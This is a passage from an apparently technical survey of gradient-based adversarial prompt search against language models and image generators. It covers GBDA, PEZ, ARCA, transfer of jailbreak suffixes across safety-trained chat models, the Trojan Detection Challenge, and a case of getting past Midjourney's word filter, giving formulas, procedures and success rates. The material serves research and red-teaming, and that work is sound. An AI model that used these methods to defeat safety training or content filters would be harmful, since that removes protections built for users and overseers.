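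Triggers optimised on Zou and colleagues' groups of models worked on some other chat models, but not on those safety-trained with human or automated preference comparisons. The average increase was zero for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, and for one version of Starling. Transfer failed even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4.

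Optimising directly on the resistant models helped little. Three triggers optimised on the larger Llama 2 Chat raised its rate of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average. When the researchers optimised three triggers on both sizes together, two produced no harmful response from either model. Results therefore vary a lot between runs, and a paper that reports only its best trigger can make an attack look more reliable than it is. The researchers do not rule out effective triggers, because several searches had not converged within the 24 hours.

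Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were far more vulnerable. The clearest example is a model that Meade and colleagues made by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 on responses from Llama 2 Chat. Without a trigger, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average across five test sets, almost the same as Llama 2 Chat's 0%. But triggers raised its rate sharply within the first few steps of the search, so it had not acquired Llama 2 Chat's resistance to attack. Vicuna, on which the July 2023 attacks worked best, also learned by imitation.

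On such models, triggers were often still universal in the original sense that they worked on new inputs. In four cases the researchers examined closely, triggers optimised on 25 requests did even better on 25 unseen requests from the same collection. They also worked on requests about other subjects, such as hate speech.

Suffixes can fail to transfer even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes on models before and after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In all three model families, the suffixes had high success rates on the original models but never worked on the adapted ones. However, the paper proposes a defence against suffix attacks, so its adapted models may be harder to attack than ordinary fine-tuned ones.

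Suffixes optimised for a single request are a harder test of universality, because the search does not select for success on other requests. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 such suffixes for each of four chat models and tried them on other requests. Transfer was common on a small Qwen model and rare on Llama 3.2 1B. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

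A better predictor was the effect of the suffix on the model's internal representation of harmfulness. To measure it, Ball and colleagues took the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each request. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gives a vector v called the refusal direction. Adding this vector to the activations makes a model more likely to refuse. If a is the activation vector for the request alone and a′ the one with the suffix attached, the push away from refusal is:

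push = a · v − a′ · v

On all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to transfer. In this account, a universal suffix works by weakening a signal that many harmful requests share. The evidence is mostly correlational, but the researchers also ran an experiment on Llama 3.2 in which they added a reward for this push to the attack's loss. At the best setting, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix, which is still only about 2%.

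Longer optimisation can make transfer worse. Zou and colleagues saw their success rate on commercial models rise during the first half of a run and then decline, although the loss on the source models kept falling. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern across requests on a single model. Suffixes that ended with a high loss, and so counted as failures, succeeded on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. *AnchorRep* proposes that long optimisation fits a suffix to the exact tokens of its own request, much as some of the 2019 reading-comprehension triggers contained tokens that helped only on BiDAF.

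## GBDA and PEZ: searching in continuous space and returning to real tokens

HotFlip, the trigger search and AutoPrompt always work from real text and replace parts of it. A continuous relaxation instead turns the choice among tokens into adjustable real numbers, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient descent and return to real tokens later. The existing methods in Zou and colleagues' July 2023 comparison were AutoPrompt and two relaxations, GBDA and PEZ. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack, to fool text classifiers. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ to write prompts for image generators and language models.

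### Why a good soft prompt matches no real text

Soft prompts, which are optimised vectors used in place of tokens, can work very well. In tests by Wen and colleagues, GPT-2 Large correctly classified 93.35% of SST-2 film reviews and 92.76% of AG's News articles when a soft prompt was placed in front of each text. The best real-token prompts they tested reached 88.33% and 77.06%.

The obvious way back to text is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a prompt has two positions, a and b, and each can hold one of two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1. The loss is

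L = (a + b − 1.2)²

A soft prompt can use any numbers, so it reaches a loss of zero at (0.6, 0.6). The nearest token to 0.6 is 1, so rounding gives the prompt (1, 1), which has a loss of 0.64. But (1, 0) has a loss of only 0.04. Rounding misses it because it moves each position up by 0.4 separately, without correcting for the combined error of 0.8.

In a real model, the tokens nearest to a soft prompt may have almost no relation to what it does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large and added a penalty that pulled the vectors towards a chosen text. They used 62 unrelated texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large corpus. The nearest tokens reproduced the chosen text almost exactly on four of the tasks and with 86% overlap on the fifth, while accuracy fell by only 0.6%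 to 2.3% on average. The tokens nearest to one soft prompt for grading film reviews formed a line of computer code. Soft prompts pulled towards texts that correctly described the task lost about as much accuracy as the others.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, and a deep network can respond to them very differently. The effect was stronger in larger models, with an accuracy loss of 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% on the largest. They warn that searching continuous space for readable prompts can therefore end at text unrelated to the task, and that searching over word probabilities has the same problem. An attacker doesn't need readable text but does need the real tokens to have a low loss, and a low loss at the soft prompt doesn't guarantee that.

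*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the same difficulty for an attack that uses a single optimised embedding. This embedding was often farther from its nearest real tokens than the attack could tolerate.

### GBDA: optimising the probabilities of tokens

GBDA searches for a probability distribution over texts. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the attacker keeps an n × V matrix of adjustable scores, one for every token at every position. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities by exponentiating its scores and dividing them by their sum. At each position, the model receives an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If one token has a probability of 1, the average is that token's embedding.

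The attacker starts the search close to the original text by giving each of its tokens a score of 12 or 15 and every other token a score of 0. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 76%, and a score of 15 about 98%.

Minimising the loss of the averaged embeddings directly would just produce another soft prompt. GBDA instead adds random noise to the scores, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax. For token j, with score θ_j and noise g_j drawn from the Gumbel distribution, the weight in the average is

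w_j = exp((θ_j + g_j) / T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v) / T)

Picking the token with the highest θ_j + g_j would draw a token at random according to its probability. The formula is a smooth version of this draw, so the attacker can compute a gradient through it. The lower the temperature T, the closer the result comes to a single token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at T = 10, 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at T = 0.1.

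In the two-position example, if each position has a probability of 0.6 for token 1, the averaged embeddings are (0.6, 0.6) and the loss is zero. But real tokens drawn from these probabilities give (1, 1) in 36% of cases, (0, 0) in 16%, and one of the two best prompts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), in 48%. Their average loss is 0.48. At a very low temperature, the noisy samples are almost real tokens, so the search minimises this average instead, and its minimum of 0.04 lies at a real prompt. But one token then nearly always has almost all the weight, and a small change in the scores has hardly any effect, so the gradient gives little guidance.

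Since GBDA was built to fool classifiers, the altered text had to keep its meaning. The attacker minimises a sum of three terms:

- The attack loss falls to zero once a wrong category's score exceeds the correct one's by a chosen margin.
- The fluency penalty is the negative log-probability of the altered text under a language model, which discourages strings that nobody would write.
- The similarity penalty is based on BERTScore, which matches each token of the original to the most similar token in the altered text, using embeddings that depend on context.

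All three accept weighted averages of tokens as input, so gradient descent can optimize their sum. Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps for each text, with 10 noisy samples per step.

To return to real text, the attacker draws a token at each position from the final probabilities, repeating up to 100 times until the classifier is wrong. In the two-position example, five draws from (0.6, 0.6) include at least one of the best prompts 96% of the time, whereas rounding never finds them. Repeated draws help less when many positions have to be right together. If the best token at each of 20 positions has a probability of 90%, only 12% of draws get all of them right.

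Even a successful draw can change when someone pastes it into an application, because the tokenizer may split the text differently. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which may be split again as "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues computed all their results on the retokenized text.

### What GBDA achieved on text classifiers

The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers before and after the attack, on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The classifiers are fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, BERT and XLM, a multilingual model.

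| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (news topics) | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

Texts sampled from the final distribution can also be used to attack other models. The researchers optimised the distribution on GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 samples on a BERT classifier, using only the label it returned. This cut accuracy on AG's News to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, a leading method that also needs the classifier's scores, cut it to 10.6% with 213 queries.

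These figures may overstate how often the attack preserved the meaning of the text, as required, because Guo and colleagues measured similarity with an automatic score. In one of their examples, a report about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union became a report about talks with Barcelona, and GPT-2 reclassified it from world news to business. In another, the classifier had to judge whether a sentence contradicted the one before it. The attack changed that sentence from "There is no assigned value" to a statement that the value varies, so the original answer may no longer be correct.

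Guo and colleagues name two limitations. GBDA can only replace tokens, because there is no simple way to insert or delete a row of the matrix, and this may make the texts less natural. The matrix is also very large, given that most successful attacks change only a few tokens. A 200-token article and a vocabulary of 50,000 require 10 million adjustable scores.

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already suggested that relaxation could reduce computation but make attacks less successful. It compared two attacks on text classifiers. The greedy attack masks each word in turn to find the most important ones, then tests every allowed replacement for them by running the classifier. With 500 possible replacements, changing five words in an average film review of 326 words takes about 2,800 runs. The Gumbel attack uses the same kind of relaxation to train a network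 that proposes the changes. It needs very few runs to attack a new text, but it succeeded less often than the greedy attack.

### PEZ: gradients at real tokens, updates to a continuous copy

Another way to avoid ending far from real text is to replace each embedding with its nearest real token after every gradient step. But if the step is small compared with the distance between tokens, the tokens never change. At (1, 1) in the two-position example, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 1.2) = 1.6 for each position. With a step size of 0.1, both numbers fall to 0.84, which rounds back to 1, and the next step repeats the same move.

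Some methods add random noise to this procedure. They borrow from Langevin sampling, which combines gradient steps with noise so that a search explores many low-loss solutions and doesn't settle in the first one it finds. The 2022 method FluentPrompt computes

P_next = nearest tokens to [P − η∇L + √(2ηβ) z]

where P is the current prompt, η the step size, z random noise and β a number that sets the amount of noise. It also penalises text that is not fluent. According to Wen and colleagues, such methods can still get stuck and may need a lot of tuning, because a suitable step size depends heavily on the model.

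PEZ keeps the small moves that rounding would erase. It stores a continuous copy of the prompt and repeats four operations:

1. Find the real token nearest to each vector in the continuous copy.
2. Run the model on these real tokens and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by the step size, from the continuous copy.
4. Go back to the first operation with the updated copy.

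At the end, the method returns the tokens nearest to the copy. Wen and colleagues took the idea from networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and +1. Developers train these networks more successfully if they store continuous weights and round them only to compute the output.

PEZ avoids the main problem of soft prompts because it measures every loss on real tokens, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass per step. But unlike AutoPrompt, it never tests whether a replacement lowers the loss. It also applies the gradient from the real tokens to a continuous copy of the prompt, which may be some distance from those tokens.

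The outcome can therefore depend heavily on the starting point. The table follows PEZ through the two-position example with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps taken | First run: copy | Real tokens | Loss | Second run: copy | Real tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.60) | (1, 1) | 0.64 | (0.70, 0.55) | (1, 1) | 0.64 |
| 1 | (0.44, 0.44) | (0, 0) | 1.44 | (0.54, 0.39) | (1, 0) | 0.04 |
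| 2 | (0.68, 0.68) | (1, 1) | 0.64 | (0.58, 0.43) | (1, 0) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.52) | (1, 1) | 0.64 | (0.62, 0.47) | (1, 0) | 0.04 |
| 4 | (0.36, 0.36) | (0, 0) | 1.44 | (0.66, 0.51) | (1, 1) | 0.64 |

In the first run, both positions start at the same value and always receive the same gradient, so they stay equal and the search never reaches (1, 0). The fifth step brings the copy back to (0.60, 0.60), and the cycle between (1, 1) and (0, 0) repeats. In the second run, the positions start at different values, and the search finds (1, 0) in one step.

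But PEZ does not stay at (1, 0). The gradient there is −0.4, which keeps pushing both numbers up until the second one passes 0.5. The published algorithm returns only the final tokens, so stopping after four steps would give (1, 1), even though the search had already found a better prompt. An attacker can avoid this by saving the best prompt found so far. In their text-classification experiments, Wen and colleagues checked the prompt on separate examples every 100 steps to decide when to stop.

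### What PEZ achieved on images and text

The main application in the PEZ paper was to find a short text that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture. The researchers used CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, and minimised

L = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the picture's vector

They ran 3,000 steps for each picture and gave the resulting prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then used a larger CLIP model to measure how similar the new images were to the original. The table gives average scores for 100 pictures from each of four collections: LAION (images from the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art (AI-generated pictures). CLIP Interrogator is a specialised tool that combines an automatic caption with phrases from a bank of more than 100,000.

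| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Nearest tokens after every step | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |

With only eight tokens, PEZ came close to the specialised tool on three collections and beat it on portraits. Its advantage over the simpler gradient methods was small, at most 0.019. Soft prompts did much worse, although Stable Diffusion and the CLIP model used in the search share a text encoder. More tokens always lowered the loss during the search, but 16 tokens produced the images most similar to the originals, so longer prompts had fitted CLIP too closely.

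Wen and colleagues also used PEZ to get past a word filter. The image service Midjourney had blocked prompts containing the word "Afghan" because of a copyright problem with a famous photograph. PEZ found a prompt without the word that still reproduced the photograph. When the researchers banned more words from its prompts, PEZ still found prompts that worked.

In text classification, PEZ did about as well as the other gradient methods on film and product reviews, and about 2 percentage points better on news. A ten-token PEZ prompt raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy on AG's News from 58.34% to 77.06%, slightly more than half the improvement from a soft prompt. The prompts also worked on other models, whereas a soft prompt can't be used on a model whose embeddings have a different size. Prompts found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model on film reviews from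 58.72% to 72.39%.

These comparisons do not establish that PEZ is better than AutoPrompt. Wen and colleagues call one of their baselines AutoPrompt, but their version takes a gradient step and moves to the nearest tokens. To save computation, it omits the exact tests of candidate tokens that the original method relies on. The tasks were also easier than attacking a chat model. GPT-2 Large classified 80.84% of film reviews correctly without an optimised prompt, so the tokens only had to improve its performance on a task it could already do.

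Wen and colleagues mostly mention limitations of the prompts, which often contain unreadable tokens and might extract harmful or private text from a model's training data. They also describe the field's understanding of embedding space as "still in its infancy".

### Comparisons with token-swapping methods

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested both relaxations on a harder task. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open base model, so that 1,000 hidden phrases would each make it produce one of 100 target strings. The contestants knew the targets and had to find phrases that produced them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the output of the 1.4-billion-parameter version matched the target.

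| Method | Match with the target |
|---|---|
| Universal trigger search (2019) | 0.03 |
| PEZ | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.056 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, public code | 0.068 |
| ARCA, Jones and colleagues' method | 0.358 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, winning team's version | 0.987 |

PEZ and GBDA scored low here because their searches failed to find the ten prompts that the organisers had planted for every target, or any others that worked. Safety training cannot explain this failure, because the model had not learned to refuse anything.

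But the table is weak evidence that relaxation itself was the cause. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which swaps real tokens, did almost as badly when run with its public code, while the winning team's version of it nearly always succeeded. Most contestants eventually scored close to 1, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could reach that level. One team found triggers much faster by starting from a known trigger for a different target. Differences in tuning, starting points and computation could therefore explain much of the gap.

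A comparison on image generators gives a similar ranking. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attacked versions of Stable Diffusion that developers had trained to stop producing certain subjects, such as churches or paintings in the style of van Gogh. They compared their own coordinate search, which changes one token at a time and tests candidates exactly, with one attack similar to PEZ and another similar to GBDA. The coordinate search had the highest success rate in 27 of 30 tests. On one model that had unlearned van Gogh's style, it succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the PEZ-like attack and 5.4% for the GBDA-like one. In some tests the PEZ-like and GBDA-like attacks did worse than an ordinary request with no attack. The researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully than the other two.

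### Later relaxations

GBDA and PEZ also had negligible success at jailbreaking aligned models, according to *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024). That paper introduced a new relaxation, PGD, and reported that it was as effective as Greedy Coordinate Gradient while needing considerably less computation.

*Claudini* (2026) tested 33 attack methods with the same amount of computation. Each had to find 15 tokens that made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets help test the search itself, because the model has no reason to refuse them and they have no meaning that could help the attacker. The average losses over five models were 11.01 for GBDA and 11.21 for PEZ, compared with 9.24 for AutoPrompt and 4.43 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. PGD scored 4.44 and ADC, another relaxation from 2024, scored 4.47. The newer relaxations therefore did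 about as well as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, although PGD's claimed saving in computation did not give it a lower loss on this task.

Relaxations later overtook token-swapping methods on the same test. In *Claudini*, AI agents wrote and tested new attack algorithms, the best of which built on ADC and reached an average loss of 1.85. The best existing method, which swaps real tokens, reached 2.51 after automatic tuning. Another test used a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. One of the ADC-based algorithms succeeded against it every time, while the best tuned existing method succeeded 82% of the time. Against OpenAI's open safety classifier, however, the strongest algorithms that the agents found were based on token swaps.

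Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, returned to Gumbel-softmax, the technique behind GBDA. Their version ran 33 times as fast as standard Greedy Coordinate Gradient and succeeded more often, though larger models resisted it with the modest computation available to the researchers. PEZ did poorly in their jailbreaking tests.

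## ARCA: searching for a prompt that yields a chosen output

In March 2023, Jones and colleagues returned to swapping real tokens, this time to help developers find a language model's failures before release, including rare ones that nobody would think to test for. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), can search for a prompt and an output at the same time. If the developer fixes the output in advance, the task is to find a prompt that produces it, which is the same as an attacker's task. Carlini and colleagues left HotFlip and the trigger search out of their June 2023 tests because they considered ARCA stronger.

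### Auditing as an optimisation problem

An audit in this sense is a search for a pair, a prompt x and an output o. The auditor writes an objective φ(x, o), which scores how well a pair matches the behaviour of interest, and then tries to

maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

Here f(x) is the model's greedy completion of x, the text it produces by always picking the most likely next token. Without the constraint that the output equal f(x), the search could pair any innocent prompt with any offensive sentence, even one the model would never produce.

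To find a prompt for one specific output, the auditor sets φ to 1 for that output and 0 for all others. To find French prompts that the model continues in English, the auditor adds a score for how French the prompt is to a score for how English the output is. Many different outputs would satisfy this second objective, so ARCA searches over the output tokens as well as the prompt, which lets it edit the output directly towards the goal. Changing only the prompt and scoring whatever the model produces would give the search little guidance when the behaviour is rare.

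A developer could also use φ to filter the outputs of a running system. Jones and colleagues prefer to audit before release because a filter blocks some harmless text by mistake, and some systems, such as a model that gives instructions to a moving robot, cannot just withhold an output. False alarms do little damage in an audit, as long as the search also finds real failures.

Picking the most likely token is an all-or-nothing step, so the constraint has no useful gradient. The researchers replaced it with a term that rewards likely outputs:

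maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The number λ sets the weight of this term. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, o must be the greedy completion, because each of its tokens then has a probability above 0.5 and every alternative token is less likely. Below 0.5, o may or may not be the greedy completion. An output with a total probability of 0.4 is not the greedy completion if a different first token has a probability of 0.6. But an output of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3 each, or 0.027 in total, is the greedy completion if every alternative token at each step has a probability below 0.3. In practice, the search often found greedy completions with probabilities far below 0.5.

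### What the gradient leaves out

ARCA starts from random tokens and updates one position at a time. It works through the prompt, then through the output if the auditor has not fixed it, and repeats. The search stops when the model's greedy completion matches the output and φ is high enough, or after a set number of iterations. At each position, ARCA shortlists candidates and tests them exactly, as AutoPrompt does. It improves on AutoPrompt in how it ranks the vocabulary to make the shortlist.

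The usual gradient estimate fails for output tokens. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a small change to an output token's embedding affects only the probabilities of later tokens. No tokens follow the last output token, so changing its embedding leaves log p(o | x) unchanged and the gradient is zero. The estimate is therefore the same for every replacement for the last token, although some may be thousands of times more likely than others.

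To repair this, ARCA splits the log-probability in two. For a candidate v in the middle of a three-token output, the split is

log p(o₁ v o₃ | x) = [log p(o₁ | x) + log p(v | x o₁)] + log p(o₃ | x o₁ v)

The search can compute the part in brackets exactly, because one forward pass on x and o₁ gives p(v | x o₁) for every token v in the vocabulary. It needs the gradient only to estimate the last term, the effect of v on what follows. At the final position this term disappears, so the ranking by log-probability is exact.

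Suppose the output has two tokens, the second is "Sanders", and the search is choosing the first.

| Candidate | Probability after the prompt | Probability of "Sanders" after the candidate | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie | 0.1 | 0.90 | −2.4 |
| Colonel | 0.0001 | 0.95 | −9.3 |

Even a perfect estimate of the effect on later tokens would rank "Colonel" higher, because "Sanders" is slightly more likely to follow it. Adding the exact part reverses the ranking.

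All the output tokens come after the prompt, so ARCA has to estimate a prompt token's whole effect on log p(o | x) and can't compute any part of it exactly. The split therefore doesn't help an attacker whose target string is fixed. For that task, ARCA's only advantage over AutoPrompt is its second change, averaging gradients.

### Averaging gradients over random tokens

HotFlip and AutoPrompt compute the gradient at the token that currently fills the position. ARCA fills the position with k random tokens in turn, computes a gradient for each and averages them. The score of a candidate v with embedding e_v is

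score(v) = e_v · (1/k) × (sum of the gradients at the k random tokens)

The k versions of the text can go through the model as one batch, so a single backward pass computes all the gradients. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging the gradients makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate for distant tokens, where a single-point estimate is least accurate.

In the one-dimensional example used for HotFlip, the loss is (e − 1)² and the current token is at 0. The slope there is −2, so ranking by it wrongly puts the token at 3 first. The slopes at the tokens 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 are −2, −1, 0 and 4, which average 0.25. Ranking by this average correctly puts the token at 3 last, but it puts the best token, at 1, only third, because a linear estimate of the loss is always lowest at one end of the range. Averaging can remove the worst mistakes, but the search still has to compute the exact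 loss for each token on its shortlist.

### Reversing GPT-2 and GPT-J

In their first experiments, Jones and colleagues fixed the output and searched for a prompt that would produce it, which they call reversing the model. They used GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. For targets, they took online comments that at least half of the human annotators had rated as toxic, and kept the very short ones. This gave 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. Prompts had two to eight tokens and could not share words with the target, which ruled out prompts that just get the model to repeat them. Each method had five runs per target, and a run succeeded only if the greedy completion matched the target exactly.

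ARCA nearly always did better than AutoPrompt and GBDA, and its lead over AutoPrompt was proportionally largest on longer targets. But on three-token targets, every method failed more than half the time. According to Carlini and colleagues, ARCA succeeded in getting toxic text from GPT-2 less than 40% of the time in this study.

Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because some strings may not be the most likely continuation of any prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore also report a normalised success rate, which excludes targets that no method reached in any run. If ARCA reaches 20 of 100 targets and the other methods reach 10 more, ARCA's raw rate is 20% and its normalised rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. For three-token targets on GPT-2, the normalised rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA, averaged over prompt lengths.

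The normalised rate is useful for comparing methods but is a poor measure of how often a search finds a prompt that exists. It excludes any target that all three methods miss, even if a suitable prompt exists. The excluded share was probably large. GBDA reached less than 1% of all three-token targets on GPT-2 but 4% of the counted ones, which suggests that only about a quarter were counted. ARCA's 58% would then correspond to a raw rate of about 15%, though this estimate is rough because prompt lengths may have differed a lot.

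*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) faces the same ambiguity. When a search fails, the prompt may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. The paper first measures how often its own method, SODA, succeeds when a prompt is known to exist. Given the model's output probabilities, SODA recovers about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 iterations. If a longer search fails, that is fairly good evidence that no four-token prompt produced the output. ARCA had no such benchmark for its toxic targets.

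The searches were also short. ARCA and AutoPrompt tested 32 candidates per update, ran for at most 50 iterations and never took more than a minute. If an iteration covers every position once, as in the published pseudocode, a search for an eight-token prompt tests at most 12,800 candidates. Zou and colleagues later ran AutoPrompt with up to 256,000 candidates, though for 20-token prompts. Longer searches might have found prompts for more of the target outputs.

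GBDA may have done worse here because Jones and colleagues took only the most likely token at each position, whereas Guo and colleagues had drawn repeated samples. Jones and colleagues partly made up for this by running eight searches in parallel from different starting points. The comparison with AutoPrompt is fairer, since both methods had the same number of candidates and iterations. The researchers report that ARCA was consistently much faster than AutoPrompt, even though it computed 32 gradients per update and AutoPrompt computed one.

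### Famous names as targets

A second test used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022 as targets. One version allowed any prompt, and the other allowed only lowercase tokens because many of the unrestricted prompts were meaningless lists of capitalised words. The table gives the average success rates on all 100 names, without normalisation.

| Model | Prompts allowed | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
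|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. ARCA and AutoPrompt did much better on senators' names than on three-token insults, perhaps because the names are common in news text and naturally follow words about politics. ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt was also larger when the prompts had to be lowercase and good ones were harder to find.

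Some of the prompts exposed errors in what the models had learned. A prompt about an Oklahoma senator made GPT-2 name John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and one about Florida's governor produced Rick Scott, who no longer held that office. But most prompts from the basic search were gibberish. To get more readable ones, the researchers added a reward for text to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability and fixed the opening words, such as "She said".

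### Why these targets were easier than a jailbreak

The attacker in these experiments controlled all the text before the output. For example, ARCA produced "pig", one of the toxic targets, with the prompt "guinea". This counts as a success because the output matches the target exactly, even though "guinea pig" is not toxic.

Carlini and colleagues point out that this degree of control is realistic for some uses, such as code completion, but not for chat applications. With a chat template in place, ARCA made Vicuna produce the chosen toxic words in fewer than a tenth of attempts.

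The best method available in early 2023 failed to find prompts for most of the three-token targets, even though neither GPT-2 nor GPT-J was trained to refuse requests. GPT-J's description on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, states that its developers did not fine-tune it for chatbots and that it may generate offensive text.

### Recovering the exact original prompt

The 2025 study by Skapars and colleagues tested ARCA on a harder version of the task, in which the search must recover the exact prompt that someone used, whereas an attacker can accept any prompt that works. The study used 10,000 prompts of one to ten random tokens and a model with 33 million parameters. ARCA and Greedy Coordinate Gradient were given about the same maximum running time as SODA.

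| Method | Recovered from the probabilities for one output token | Recovered from 25 tokens of output text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

ARCA's averaged gradients gave it no advantage over Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which computes the gradient only at the current tokens. The winning team's version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient also beat ARCA in the Trojan Detection Challenge, but the public code for Greedy Coordinate Gradient did not.

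SODA is a continuous relaxation, like GBDA, and Skapars and colleagues attribute its lead partly to using gradients at points between real tokens as well as at the tokens themselves. But most of that lead depends on seeing the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which contain far more information about the prompt than the text does. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has only its text to aim for. With text alone, even SODA rarely recovered the prompt, partly because many prompts can produce the same output.

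### Searching for the prompt and the output together

The split matters when the search also has to choose the output. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues searched for harmless prompts that led to toxic outputs, without fixing the outputs in advance. They scored each token's toxicity separately and added up the scores, because when a neural classifier scored whole texts, the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. A prompt-output pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01, at least one output token scored above 0.5, and the output was the model's greedy completion of the prompt.

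On both models, ARCA reliably found such pairs at every combination of lengths tested, while AutoPrompt never found one. AutoPrompt's gradient ignores how likely an output token is to follow the text before it, so the search keeps choosing toxic words that the model would not produce there. The result is strong evidence for the split but not evidence that AutoPrompt is a poor attack, since Shin and colleagues designed it to change only the prompt.

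Jones and colleagues then required the prompts to begin with a celebrity's name and "is a" or "has a". They found hundreds of prompts that GPT-2 completed with abusive or defamatory statements. However, the score rated each token separately, so some prompts passed even though the whole phrase already hinted at a crime.

ARCA also found French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English, though it succeeded less often than on the toxicity task. AutoPrompt again never succeeded. Many of the French prompts consisted of words that also exist in English, such as "chef", "latitude" and "tenant", so their English continuations are less surprising than the language scores make them seem.

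Later auditing tools have often replaced the token search with language models that write the prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* (2023), for example, describes a model trained on text in reverse order, which can work back from an output to a prompt that would lead to it. This model found natural-sounding prompts for chosen outputs more successfully than gradient-based methods did. Current auditors such as Anthropic's Bloom make testing cheap, but *BLOOM-WILT* criticises them for lacking the optimisation pressure needed to find rare behaviours efficiently.

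### Transfer to GPT-3

Jones and colleagues also tested whether prompts found on GPT-2 would work on a larger model whose weights they did not have. They took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with two-token toxic comments and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3. Half of the prompts produced the same first token as on GPT-2, but only 4 produced the identical output. The researchers read the outputs and judged 21 to be toxic.

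It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the attack transferring. The study reports no comparison with other prompts, and most of the GPT-2 prompts in a random sample from the same experiment already contained swear words or insults. A model that continues text in the same tone would produce some toxic outputs from such prompts even if the search had found nothing specific to exploit.

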